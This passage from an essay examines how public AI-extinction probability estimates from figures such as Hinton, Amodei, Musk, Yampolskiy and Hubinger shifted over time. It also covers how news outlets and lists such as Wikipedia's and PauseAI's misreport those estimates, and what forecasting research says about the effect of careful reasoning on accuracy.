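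Huang's complaint about past predictions is stronger, at least on timing. In 2016 Hinton predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years. By 2025 he admitted he had been wrong by about a factor of three, which would move the date to around 2031, so even the corrected forecast has yet to come true. A record like this is a reason to distrust a forecast of "within a decade", but it has less bearing on whether AI could ever be catastrophic. The extinction estimate itself can't yet have failed, because a person who gives 10–20% over thirty years thinks survival is the most likely outcome.

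Hinton's bus example doesn't depend much on the exact number. You would also stay off a bus with a 1% chance of crashing, so his estimate could be ten times too high and he would still be right about what to do. But people do board buses with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, so his argument also requires some reason to think the risk from AI is not so small that we would ordinarily ignore it.

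He has been more consistent about a lower bound than about any single estimate. His 2023 answer of between 0 and 100 percent excluded nothing. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in April 2025 he said the chance was surely more than 1% and less than 99%. On *Newsnight* he said it would be silly to put it at only 1%. He stands by the claim that the chance is above 1%, and Huang would have to dispute that claim.

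Hinton's 1% floor is also in some tension with his insistence that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Presumably, ruling out extreme confidence takes less knowledge than choosing a number. Someone who has no idea how a new kind of machine will behave shouldn't be 99% sure that it is safe. But the same argument could apply to many other inventions, and people don't give each of them a 1% chance of ending the world. Hinton treats AI differently because humans have never made anything smarter than themselves. A skeptic who doubts that AI will become much smarter than people, or that greater intelligence would give it the power to take over, won't accept the floor.

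The bus example is also weak because a passenger loses very little by waiting for the next bus. Giving up or delaying AI would have downsides, and Huang would probably call them enormous. Still, Huang said in the same podcast that labs that lack control of their AI shouldn't ship it. And on the day the Guardian interview appeared, Hinton and Bengio joined hundreds of other scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. People can support either policy without settling whether the right number is 20%, 10% or 2%.

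LeCun, who is far less worried than Hinton, has also said that any guess is a wild one. According to Scribner's article on how AI could kill us, he still considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That comparison is easier to stand by than the figure of under 0.01% that lists give for him, because his view of AI could change without changing which of the two he thinks is more likely.

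### Amodei and Musk

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on a podcast in 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization was 10–25%. He included misuse of AI by people and states as well as failures of the AI itself. In 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

We can't tell whether he has become more worried. If we take the middle of his old range, 17.5%, his odds rose by a factor of about 1.6, but if he already leaned towards the top of the range, they didn't rise at all. He also described the event more vaguely the second time. Things could go really, really badly for a country or an economy without a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and a broader event should get a higher probability. He gave no reason that would help us tell whether he changed his mind, was answering a different question,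 or the difference is just noise.

In his 2023 answer, Amodei also said that if nothing goes catastrophically wrong, AI will go "not just fine" but really, really great. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes this, but it describes the 10–25% as the chance that AI "could destroy humanity", a narrower and more final outcome than the one he had described. Both his 2023 and 2025 statements were broad, but a reader who started from Axios' wording would see the 2025 statement as a change from extinction to something milder.

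Amodei's long essays would be a natural place for a considered estimate, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), about the benefits of powerful AI, contains no probability of catastrophe. He published *We must pace the frontier* in September 2026, the same week Hubinger's 10% spread around the world. Ronacher (2026), a software developer, says in the response *P(doom)* that Amodei describes a scenario in which AI systems persist as networks of hijacked computers, and that he proposes, as part of the solution, having an outside organization evaluate the labs. Amodei also warns that an agreement to slow down would be dangerous if China broke it without anyone noticing.

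Ronacher looked up Amodei's probability on Wikipedia and found the old 10–25%, which he took to mean the chance of "something bad happening". Amodei had given that estimate on a podcast three years earlier, yet it still served as his position in a discussion of his new essay.

The proposals in the essay will make any later estimate from Amodei harder to interpret. If the labs do slow down and he then says 15%, he might mean that the slowdown has made the world safer, or he might have decided that he was too worried in 2025. To find out which, someone would have to ask him what he thinks the risk would have been without the slowdown.

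Elon Musk's numbers vary less than their reputation suggests. At a conference in March 2024, he said that AI might end humanity and that he probably agreed with Hinton's figure of about 10 or 20%. In early 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was about 20%, and Scribner was still reporting that figure in September 2026. Moving from 15%, the middle of the earlier range, to 20% multiplies the odds by about 1.4, a change that rounding alone could produce.

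The bigger problem with Musk's number is that it may not be independent of Hinton's. Musk cited Hinton in 2024, and when Hinton gave his 10–20% on CBS in April 2025, he said he was in "the unfortunate position" of agreeing with Musk. Each could sincerely feel that the other's view supported his own, so a list that includes both may contain little more than one opinion that each man has heard from the other. Aird's distinction between independent impressions and all-things-considered estimates should prevent this kind of cascade. Hinton said at METR that his independent impression was more than 50%, but Musk seems never to have made the distinction.

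It is also hard to predict what Musk will do from his estimate, because his position on how fast to develop AI has changed much more than the estimate has. In early 2024, when his estimate was 10–20%, Axios described him as racing to release his AI model, Grok. By September 2026, when it was about 20%, Ronacher counted him among those who wanted to pace frontier AI development.

### Yampolskiy and Aaronson

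Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, has given the highest well-known estimates. In a 2024 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, he said there was a 99.9% chance of AI wiping out humanity within a hundred years. Scribner gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%, and Yampolskiy has also said 99.999999%.

These numbers look alike because they all begin with 99, and a listener will take each of them to mean "almost certainly". But they imply very different chances of survival:

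- 99.9% leaves 1 chance in 1,000;
- 99.99% leaves 1 in 10,000;
- 99.999999% leaves 1 in 100 million.

From Yampolskiy's first figure to his last, the odds of doom rise by a factor of about 100,000. Evidence that strong would move someone from 50% to 99.999%. No discovery about AI in recent years could justify such a change, and Yampolskiy hasn't pointed to one, so the extra nines are almost certainly for emphasis.

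Even so, if we take 99.999999% literally, he would have to think that the chance of a mistake anywhere in his argument is less than 1 in 100 million. He argues that nobody can keep a superintelligence under control forever, any more than they can build a perpetual motion machine. Long mathematical proofs have contained errors that experts missed for years, and his argument is much less exact than a proof.

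Yampolskiy's number makes more sense as a conditional probability. He urges people not to build superintelligence, which would be pointless if he thought the chance that they would listen was below 1 in 100 million. He presumably means that doom is nearly certain if someone builds it. His unconditional estimate would then depend mainly on how likely he thinks that is, and it could be far lower than any figure that lists give for him.

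Stability by itself means little, as Yampolskiy's answers show. If we ignore the number of nines, he is the most consistent person in this section, since every answer means "almost certain". But an estimate this close to 100% has practically no room to rise, and it would fall only if he came to doubt the argument itself, which ordinary news about AI gives him no reason to do. He may find the argument conclusive or think the number is an effective slogan, but his consistency isn't evidence that he has been checking his number against events.

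Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years working on AI safety at OpenAI, has changed his estimate much more than Hinton, Amodei or Musk. In a March 2023 blog post, he gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher chance that it would play a central role in saving humanity. In October 2026 he gave a range of 5–50%, using a broader definition of doom.

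We can use other people's numbers to make a rough guess at how much of the rise comes from the definition. Christiano put the death of most humans at 20% and irreversible damage to humanity's future at 46%, so for him the broader event was 2.3 times as likely. The domain experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave 3% to existential risk from AI and 12% to an AI catastrophe, a factor of four. If we multiply Aaronson's 2% by these factors, we get about 5% to 8%.

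The new definition could therefore explain the bottom of his range without any change in his views, but it can't plausibly explain the top. If his probability of extinction were still 2%, a 50% chance of doom would mean that 24 of every 25 doom scenarios leave humanity alive. That is possible under a very broad definition, but he more likely also became more worried, or much less sure. Three and a half years of rapid progress in AI would be a good reason for either.

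A range of 5–50% also commits him to less than a single number would. The odds at the top are 19 times the odds at the bottom, so almost any later estimate would be consistent with it. But the range shows readers how uncertain he is, which "2%" did not. The change would have been easy to interpret if he had answered the 2023 question again before answering the new one.

### How much should an estimate move?

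There is a way to test whether someone's probability moves too much. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published it in 2021. Take each change in the probability, square it, and add up the squares until the outcome is settled. For a person who updates correctly, the expected total is

p(1 − p),

where p is the probability they started with. The reason is that a correct updater can't predict the direction of their next change. The changes are therefore uncorrelated, and their expected squares add up to the variance of the final outcome, which is either 0 or 1.

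If someone starts at 50% and updates correctly on evidence, the squared changes in their estimate have an expected total of 0.25 by the time the answer is known. Each swing between 33% and 66% adds about 0.11. Three such swings, which could happen within a week, would exceed the total that evidence should produce over decades, so Christiano was right to call them noise.

Hinton's estimates give a very different result. Suppose we ignore the changes in the question he was answering and say that he went from 10% to 15% to 20%, then back through 15% to 10%. The squares of those four five-point changes add up to 0.01, while the expected total for someone starting at 10% is 0.09. His answers vary no more than those of a careful person learning about AI might.

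The test is much worse at detecting too little movement. If an estimate starts at 10% and catastrophe never comes, it may drift down to zero in small steps. Most of the expected 0.09 comes from the rare cases in which the estimate climbs to 100%. So a number that has barely moved in three years doesn't show that its owner has ignored the evidence. We would have to know what they learned in that time, and whether the good news and the bad news roughly cancelled.

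Considered estimates are not obviously steadier than offhand ones. The table lists the main changes from this section and three from earlier sections, in order of size. Where someone gave a range, the factor is based on the middle of it, except in Aaronson's case.

| Person | Change | Odds multiplied by | What else changed, or didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10–20% (2024) to 10% (2026) | 0.6 | The horizon fell from thirty years to ten |
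| Musk | 10–20% (2024) to about 20% (2025) | 1.4 | Very little |
| Amodei | 10–25% (2023) to 25% (2025) | 1.6 | Vaguer event |
| Carlsmith | 5% (2021) to over 10% (2022) | At least 2.1 | He published no new premise probabilities |
| Christiano | 4% to about 10% for the next year (both 2026) | 2.7 | The second was an order of magnitude |
| Aaronson | 2% (2023) to 5–50% (2026) | 2.6 to 49 | Broader definition |
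| Hendrycks | About 20% (2021) to over 80% (2023) | At least 16 | He gave no event, date or reasons |
| Yampolskiy | 99.9% to 99.999999% | About 100,000 | No evidence that could justify it |

Carlsmith's long report gives the most considered estimate in the table, but within thirteen months he revised it by more than Musk or Amodei revised theirs. Judging care by stability would therefore rank a podcast remark above a report that took months to write. Five of the eight changes are smaller than fourfold, so noise could explain them whether the estimates were spoken or written.

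When a considered estimate changes, readers have a better chance of finding out why. Carlsmith could have said which of his six premises had become more likely, and readers who followed AI in 2022 could then have checked whether events supported the change. He didn't, so his revision is about as hard to interpret as Amodei's. Hinton's remark about his shrinking time window, made in a live television interview, explains more about how his thinking changed than Carlsmith's note does.

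Small movements can have an innocent explanation too. Participants in structured debates spent far longer on the question than any podcast guest, and they also changed their numbers very little. Many had already heard the main arguments on both sides and allowed for them. But nobody can fully allow for news in advance. A person whose number for the next ten years was the same in late 2026 as in early 2023 should be able to say what they expected AI to do between those dates and why its progress didn't surprise them.

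## How do journalists and compilers treat the two kinds?

Most readers see a speaker's estimate in a news article or on a list and can't ask why it changed. The reporter or compiler has already decided how much of the explanation to include.

An unusually large number of people saw Hubinger's estimate. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, adding that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

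The post passes some of the four tests in the first section. It specifies an event (AI killing all humans) and a period of ten years, but no conditions. Hubinger presented the number as his own view and could have revised it before posting, though he was reacting to very recent news. He gave no reasoning for the number itself. He also gave only a lower bound, so he could have written the same sentence whether his estimate was 11% or 60%.

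### What reporters kept and what they changed

Most reporters got the number right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted the whole post. The editors added that such warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but that members of Congress needed to know about them. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* was more careful still, telling readers that this was a personal estimate and not a company forecast, that such probabilities are not measurements, and that many serious researchers give far lower ones.

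In May 2023, headline writers had differed over which of Christiano's two podcast numbers to use. Hubinger, by contrast, gave only one number and stated the event and the period with it, so reporters who copied his words included both.

The mistakes were mostly small changes in wording that altered the meaning. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, left "more than" out of the headline, which turned a lower bound into an estimate. The article's summary also put the chance at 10% "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not stated. A 10% chance without safeguards could mean an overall chance far below 10% if safeguards are likely to be in place and work well.

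CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* both attach the number to the word "could". Read literally, this is the chance that AI will be able to kill everyone, not the chance that it will. Few readers will have taken it that way, but the two probabilities can differ enormously. The world's nuclear arsenals, for example, could certainly kill a great many people this year but probably won't.

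Tom's Hardware also opened by reporting that Hubinger had "reassured the public" that Anthropic was trying its best. In the post, the statement about trying its best leads up to the admission that the company has no plan. The article's subheading put the risk slightly below the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs.

Two outlets got basic facts wrong. The headline of Briefly News' *Shut It Down* called Hubinger a former employee, which makes his statement sound like a grievance. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's 10% estimate to Coxon and combined it with Coxon's deadline. At a constant rate, 10% per decade is about 4% by the end of 2030, so the headline more than doubled the risk for those years. The summary directly beneath it correctly attributes the estimate to Hubinger and gives the right period.

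### The second post

In a follow-up post, Hubinger explained that he was worried about future superintelligence, not present models. Fox Business quoted this in full, and Gaydio, a British radio station, quoted the main points. The Next Web left it out, as did Nolan (2026) in the Fortune article *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Axios didn't quote it either, but made much the same point, telling readers that nobody was warning of an imminent threat and that the concern was about systems that could soon improve themselves.

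In the follow-up, Hubinger explains which systems worry him, but not how he arrived at 10%. Some of his reasons are in an essay he had published ten months earlier under his LessWrong username, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He had adapted it from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, and he thanked 19 people for their comments. In it he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" and sets out to explain why he is still very worried about future ones. He drew the same distinction in the follow-up, so he didn't invent it to calm people down after the number spread.

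Axios, Fortune, Fox Business and The Next Web did not mention the essay. Hubinger doesn't seem to have published a breakdown of the 10% since. The number that spread therefore counts as offhand by the second test, although Hubinger had thought and written about the subject at length.

### Whose numbers did reporters put next to it?

Readers new to p(doom) estimates will judge one by the numbers around it. In its article on the extinction debate, Axios put Hubinger's estimate next to Hinton's 10–20%, Musk's 20% and Amodei's 25%, and said that influential people had echoed Hubinger's position for years. This makes Hubinger's estimate look ordinary, though Hinton's 2024 estimate of 10–20% was for extinction within thirty years, which implies a lower risk per decade than Hubinger's.

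Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", not of extinction. Windows Central quoted those words in 2025 but still described his estimate as a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all".

Nolan chose the 2022 AI Impacts survey instead of famous individuals, which should give a better idea of what researchers in general believe. He cites its medians of 5% and 10%, and calls the second, for losing control of AI, close to Hubinger's number. The percentages are close, but the survey question had no deadline and also covered permanent disempowerment. If the respondents were thinking of the next century, 10% is about 1% per decade, a tenth of Hubinger's lower bound.

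Scribner's explainer for Axios had the widest selection of estimates, from Yampolskiy's to LeCun's. It warned readers that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. But it didn't say which meaning each person used, so readers couldn't tell which numbers were comparable.

In the Scientific American article *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall instead asked security experts about the warnings. They argued that the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic. Readers can look up those incidents, unlike a second probability estimate.

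Whether Hubinger's view counts as extreme depends on what it is compared with. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, wrote that the views of AI risk that had reached the public were some of the most extreme. Hubinger's number looks moderate next to the Axios list but very high next to the survey, once we allow for the deadline.

Some critics thought Hubinger shouldn't have given a number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that most non-technical people, journalists included, hear "10%" from the head of alignment science and assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. The Next Web's article shows that reporters can avoid this mistake. Gaydio reported that Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the British prime minister, cited Hubinger's comments the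 next day in a letter calling for an international treaty on AI.

Without the number, the warning would have been almost as alarming, because it would still have included "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." It would also have been even harder to interpret, since people can say "could" about a risk of one in a million.

### Wikipedia's table

News articles are soon forgotten, but lists stay online, and journalists use their numbers in later articles. The best-known list is on Wikipedia's p(doom) page. On December 5, 2026, its table had 39 rows, each with a person, a number, a short description and, in most cases, a date.

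The count below sorts the rows by the first source each one cites. A news article counts as press even if it reports something the person said on a podcast or posted online. Written answers to questions count as the person's own writing.

| First source cited | Rows | People |
|---|---|---|
| Press article | 17 | Amodei, Andreessen, Bengio, Booch, Christiano, Hendrycks, Hubinger, Khan, LeCun, Leike, Musk, Newton, Ord, Roose, Shear, Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky |
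| Podcast, video or transcript | 15 | Aaronson, Altman, Buterin, Critch, Destiny, Duvenaud, Fridman, Hassabis, Hinton, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Leahy, MacAskill, Mann, Mowshowitz |
| Social media post | 4 | 15, Irving, Mostaque, Tegmark |
| The person's own longer writing | 3 | Karnofsky, Legg, Silver |

For only three of the 39 numbers, the table cites something the person wrote that is longer than a social media post. A few of the numbers it cites to press articles originated elsewhere. Ord's 10% comes from his book, though the table cites an ABC News article. But Christiano's 50% and Yampolskiy's 99.9% come from podcasts, Musk's number from a conference and Hubinger's from his post. Eight of the press rows appear to rely on two articles from 2023, one in Fast Company and one in The New York Times.

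Wikipedia's table and PauseAI's list both leave out Carlsmith, although he published the most explicit considered estimate. Both include Kokotajlo, but Wikipedia gives the 70–80% from a 2025 video rather than the more considered 65% from his review of Carlsmith's report. The compilers probably don't favor offhand estimates on purpose. They collect well-known people, who mostly give their numbers in interviews.

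Several rows also misrepresent their sources:

| Person | What the table gives | What the source supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | About 5–50%, May 23, 2025 | He gave this answer in May 2011. The 2025 date is the day an editor retrieved the page. |
| Marc Andreessen | 0%, June 19, 2024 | The article is from March 2024, and the June date is again the day of retrieval. |
| Toby Ord | 10%, October 8, 2023 | He published the number in 2020. |
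| Dario Amodei | 10–25%, September 17, 2025 | He gave the range in 2023. On the 2025 date he said 25%. |
| Holden Karnofsky | 10–90%, August 29, 2022 | He was describing which odds he considers reasonable for other people to hold. |

Legg's row has the worst dating error. He gave his estimate more than a decade before ChatGPT came out, and it is older than any other dated estimate in the table. But a reader who wants to know whether the experts have become more worried would take it for one of the newer ones.

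Karnofsky's row misleads in a different way. Considering a scenario where someone develops transformative AI very soon, he wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He was criticizing overconfidence, and the table would show the same number whether his own estimate was 15% or 85%.

The entries for Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are both "greater than 0%". Altman had called the risk big enough to take seriously, and Hassabis had called it worth researching very carefully, but neither remark gave a probability. A column of numbers can't easily show that someone declined to give one, so the editors chose a number that almost nobody would dispute.

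The same column mixes conditional and unconditional probabilities. Irving's 50% applies if someone creates superintelligence, and Legg's answer was about the year after human-level AI arrives. Hubinger's 10% depends on neither condition. Someone who accepts Irving's 50% and sees a one-in-five chance of superintelligence within the decade would also arrive at 10% for the decade, even though Irving's figure is five times Hubinger's. A footnote explains Irving's condition, but Legg's row has no footnote.

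Almost all of the table's definitions are in footnotes. Thirteen rows have a footnote, and only four of those specify a period for the catastrophe. For the other 35 people, a reader can't tell without leaving the page whether the number covers ten years or all of the future.

Even so, the table is better than most of the press coverage. It gives dates for 30 of the 39 people, and most of the dates are right or nearly right. The footnotes give Hendrycks's earlier estimate of about 20%, the inputs behind Bengio's 20%, and a link to the post in which Christiano explained his numbers. Hinton's row lists both of his 2024 estimates and labels each correctly, while the newspapers and broadcasters that quote his 10–20% rarely mention the other estimate.

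### Lists that copy from lists

Wikipedia gives LeCun's p(doom) as under 0.01%, citing TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, from April 2024. That article describes him as one of the three godfathers of AI, who works at Meta and thinks doom is less likely than an asteroid strike. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* describes him in nearly the same words. The TechRadar article is mainly about Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.999999%, which he had posted a few weeks earlier with a link to PauseAI's list.

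TechRadar therefore probably took its numbers from PauseAI, and Wikipedia took LeCun's from TechRadar. If so, a campaign group's entry now looks like a news outlet's finding. LeCun may never have given a percentage. If he only said that doom was less likely than an asteroid, whoever first turned his remark into "under 0.01%" translated it loosely, because 0.01% is a hundred times Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets.

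PauseAI ranks its entries from highest to lowest, while Wikipedia lists them alphabetically. PauseAI's list contains 22 people, four survey groups and five everyday or proverbial dangers. Ten pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette rank between Yudkowsky and Hendrycks, and a single pull ranks just below Amodei. With one bullet in six chambers, a single pull has a 17% chance of killing the player, and ten pulls have an 84% chance if the player spins the cylinder each time.

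These comparisons give people a feeling for the size of a number. But a pull of the trigger can kill one person immediately, while most of the estimates around it concern a whole civilization over an unspecified number of years. PauseAI specifies the period for two of the other dangers, a year of weekly BASE jumping and the yearly risk of a shark attack.

Ranking also reduces every answer to a single position. Karnofsky and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, both appear in Wikipedia's table at 10–90%, a range so wide that it is barely an estimate. PauseAI lists them next to Mostaque and Christiano, who are at 50%. It ranks machine learning researchers by their mean estimate, which was about 15% in 2023, and gives the median of 5–10% only in a note. The median would have placed the researchers below Buterin's 12% instead of above it.

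A short note can be very informative, though. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, comments on his own entry that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". This implies that his probability of doom is 40% and that he expects most of the good outcomes to come from a pause in AI development. If pausing accounts for 50 of those 60 points, his probability of doom without a pause would be 40/50, or 80%. Few entries on any list allow that kind of calculation.

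Michael Aird built a database of existential risk estimates meant to keep quotations and context with the numbers. Quotations prevent many of the mistakes above. Karnofsky's sentence shows that he wasn't giving his own estimate, and Legg's answer shows that his was conditional. The If Anyone Builds It collection of quotations includes enough of Mostaque's post to show that he qualified his 50% with "especially given the approach we are taking right now", whereas Wikipedia has only the number. Quotations take longer to read and can't be sorted, which is probably why people more often cite the tables.

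### Who gets onto a list?

A list of accurate estimates can still mislead if worried people are more likely to be on it. In 2026 someone posted on the Effective Altruism Forum about a tool for searching 392 episodes of podcasts that often cover AI safety, such as 80,000 Hours and AXRP. The post presented estimates from 10% to 99%. One reader replied that this range left out the many people who give a lower number or refuse to give one. Another said the selection bias was huge, because people who appear on safety podcasts, or who use the term p(doom) at all, tend to have higher estimates than people who don't.

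The tool's creator agreed. Skeptics like LeCun and Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, don't usually appear on those shows, and when they do, they tend to reject the premise instead of giving a number. Compilers can therefore miss skeptics either because hosts didn't choose them as guests or because they gave no percentage.

Suppose, for example, that 100 out of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 30% and the other 900 put it at 3%. A fifth of the more worried group give their number on a podcast, but only one in a hundred of the others do. A list compiled from podcasts would then have 20 people at 30% and nine at 3%. Its median would be 30%, ten times the median for all 1,000 researchers, even if the compiler copied every number correctly.

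By a rough calculation, the median estimate in Wikipedia's table is 20%. We took the middle of each range, treated limits such as ">80%" as exact, used Hinton's all-things-considered estimate and left out Altman and Hassabis. The median researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave 5%. Selection probably explains part of that gap, but we can't tell how much, because the people in the table answered different questions, and many answered more recently.

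Four of the 15 recordings in Wikipedia's table are from *Doom Debates*, a podcast about doom that attracts people with lower estimates as well as high ones. Two of these guests gave 85%, Buterin gave 12%, and the streamer Destiny gave 5%.

Journalists also choose which experts to quote. In the week of Hubinger's post, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine experts. Three of the five experts in The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* answered no. The two articles would give readers very different ideas of what experts think, even if both quoted everyone accurately.

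Some of the forum post's numbers also differ from Wikipedia's. The post put the philosopher Will MacAskill at 10–20%, while Wikipedia gives 1–10%. Wikipedia's figure is easier to check because the article links to a passage 57 minutes into an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The creator of the search tool also mentioned MacAskill's remarks on the podcast, but didn't specify an episode. Neither compiler states which outcome the number refers to, so both could have copied correctly from different answers.

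The post gave an estimate of around 20% for both Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander. But If Anyone Builds It quotes a 2023 statement in which Kokotajlo put the probability of doom at 70% and called people below about 20% very unreasonable, and Wikipedia lists his 2025 estimate as 70–80%. The 20% is probably Alexander's alone. The post also attributed an estimate of about 10% to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google. Wikipedia attributes 10% to Lex Fridman and cites Fridman's interview with Pichai. If both numbers come from that conversation, one of the compilers has credited the wrong speaker.

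### Do the warnings solve the problem?

Compilers can reply that they warn their readers. PauseAI explains above its list that people use different definitions and often don't specify a time horizon, "which makes comparing a bit difficult". Wikipedia notes in its introduction that the outcomes differ from one prediction to another, and later reports criticism of p(doom) as an unhelpful measure. Compilers can also say that a list shows how widely opinions differ, which a news article about one person can't do.

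The warnings are accurate and should stop a careful reader from treating the numbers as answers to the same question. But people copy numbers out of a list without copying the warning above it, as Ronacher did with Amodei's estimate. A note next to each number works better because someone who looks up a single person is more likely to see it.

Neither PauseAI nor Wikipedia tells readers how people got onto its list, or that skeptics are less likely to give a number.

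Lists do show the range of opinion, as their defenders say. Wikipedia's table runs from 0% to 99.999999%, which makes clear that the experts disagree. But one person at each end is enough to produce that range, and the table can't show how many researchers are near 5% and how many are near 90%. Surveys show this better. To its credit, PauseAI includes some surveys in its ranking, but it gives the 2,778 researchers who answered the 2023 survey one line, the same as Emad Mostaque.

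## Does working a number out make it more accurate?

Nobody can answer this by checking estimates of AI extinction against events. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts, and humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which forecasts were better. Survival would favor a 0.1% estimate of extinction over a 20% estimate by a factor of only about 1.25, because the first implies a 99.9% chance of survival and the second implies 80%.

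The evidence is therefore indirect. Some comes from forecasts on other subjects, where the answers are now known, and the rest from projects in which people spent weeks or months on the AI question.

### The experts whom journalists call

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going. Tetlock went on to collect more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. In his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident and less accurate than their obscure colleagues.

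Everyone in the study answered the same kind of structured question, so the famous experts did worse even without an interviewer in front of them. That is a reason to be wary of lists like Wikipedia's, which consist mostly of people interviewers wanted to hear from, but it doesn't show that those people would have forecast better if they had written out their reasoning.

It may not hold for AI either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had done better but were still too slow. The leaders of AI companies, whom journalists often quote, were only slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. They probably benefited from seeing unreleased models,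 which helps much more with forecasting what AI will be able to do than with forecasting whether it will kill people.

### Bias, information and noise

Better evidence about the effect of care itself comes from a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people gave probabilities for hundreds of events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) used the results to work out why some groups forecast better than others.

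They explain their three terms with a coin tossed twice. A forecaster who knows nothing should give two heads a probability of 25%. One who learns the result of the first toss will say 0% or 50%, and that variation reflects information. One who learns the result of an unrelated toss, and wrongly thinks it matters, will also say 0% or 50%, but that variation is noise. A forecaster who believes the coin favors heads will give estimates that are too high on average, which is bias.

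The researchers randomly assigned people to take a short probability course or no course, and to work alone or in teams that debated their forecasts. The course taught people to look for comparable past events, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Each year, the organizers also put the top 2% of forecasters, the superforecasters, into their own teams. The table gives accuracy as a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The last three columns give the improvement from each source, as a percentage of the less accurate group's score.

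| Comparison | Questions | Median forecasters per question | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without and with training | 191 | 75 and 54 | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 191 | 54 and 68 | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecaster teams | 140 | 70 and 52 | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

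Reduced noise was the largest source of improvement in every comparison. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the course to reduce bias. They concluded that superforecasters owe their success more to discipline than to unusually clever readings of the news. But the third row compares different people, so some of the improvement there may come from talent.

These results suggest that a person who works methodically and argues with colleagues will give less erratic numbers than one who answers on the spot. They also show how much forecasters depend on knowing how often similar things happen, which nobody knows for human extinction from AI. Only about 19% of the changes in the questions happened. A person who had known this and answered 19% every time would have scored about 0.15, better than the trained individuals and almost as well as the trained teams.

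Every question in the analysis also had a clear answer within 180 days, and the forecasts in the table date from 30 days before the answer. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) warns that the accuracy of tournament forecasters depends on questions like these, which are much tidier than most real decisions. No one could apply the same analysis to p(doom), either. Satopää and colleagues needed many outcomes to separate noise from bias, and they consider doing so arguably impossible for a single event.

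### Asking yourself twice

Averaging different people's estimates also helps, and Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. A person alone can get a little of this benefit. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They asked for a second guess without warning, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as another person's opinion would have, and a guess three weeks later helped about a third as much.

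How people make the second guess matters too. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009) had 101 students estimate the dates of historical events. Some of them had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and answer again. Averaging their two answers reduced the error by about 4%, but averaging barely helped students who simply answered again.

Unlike a podcast guest, an author who returns to a draft over several months is in the same position as the people who waited three weeks. But gains of this size are tiny compared with the disagreements about AI.

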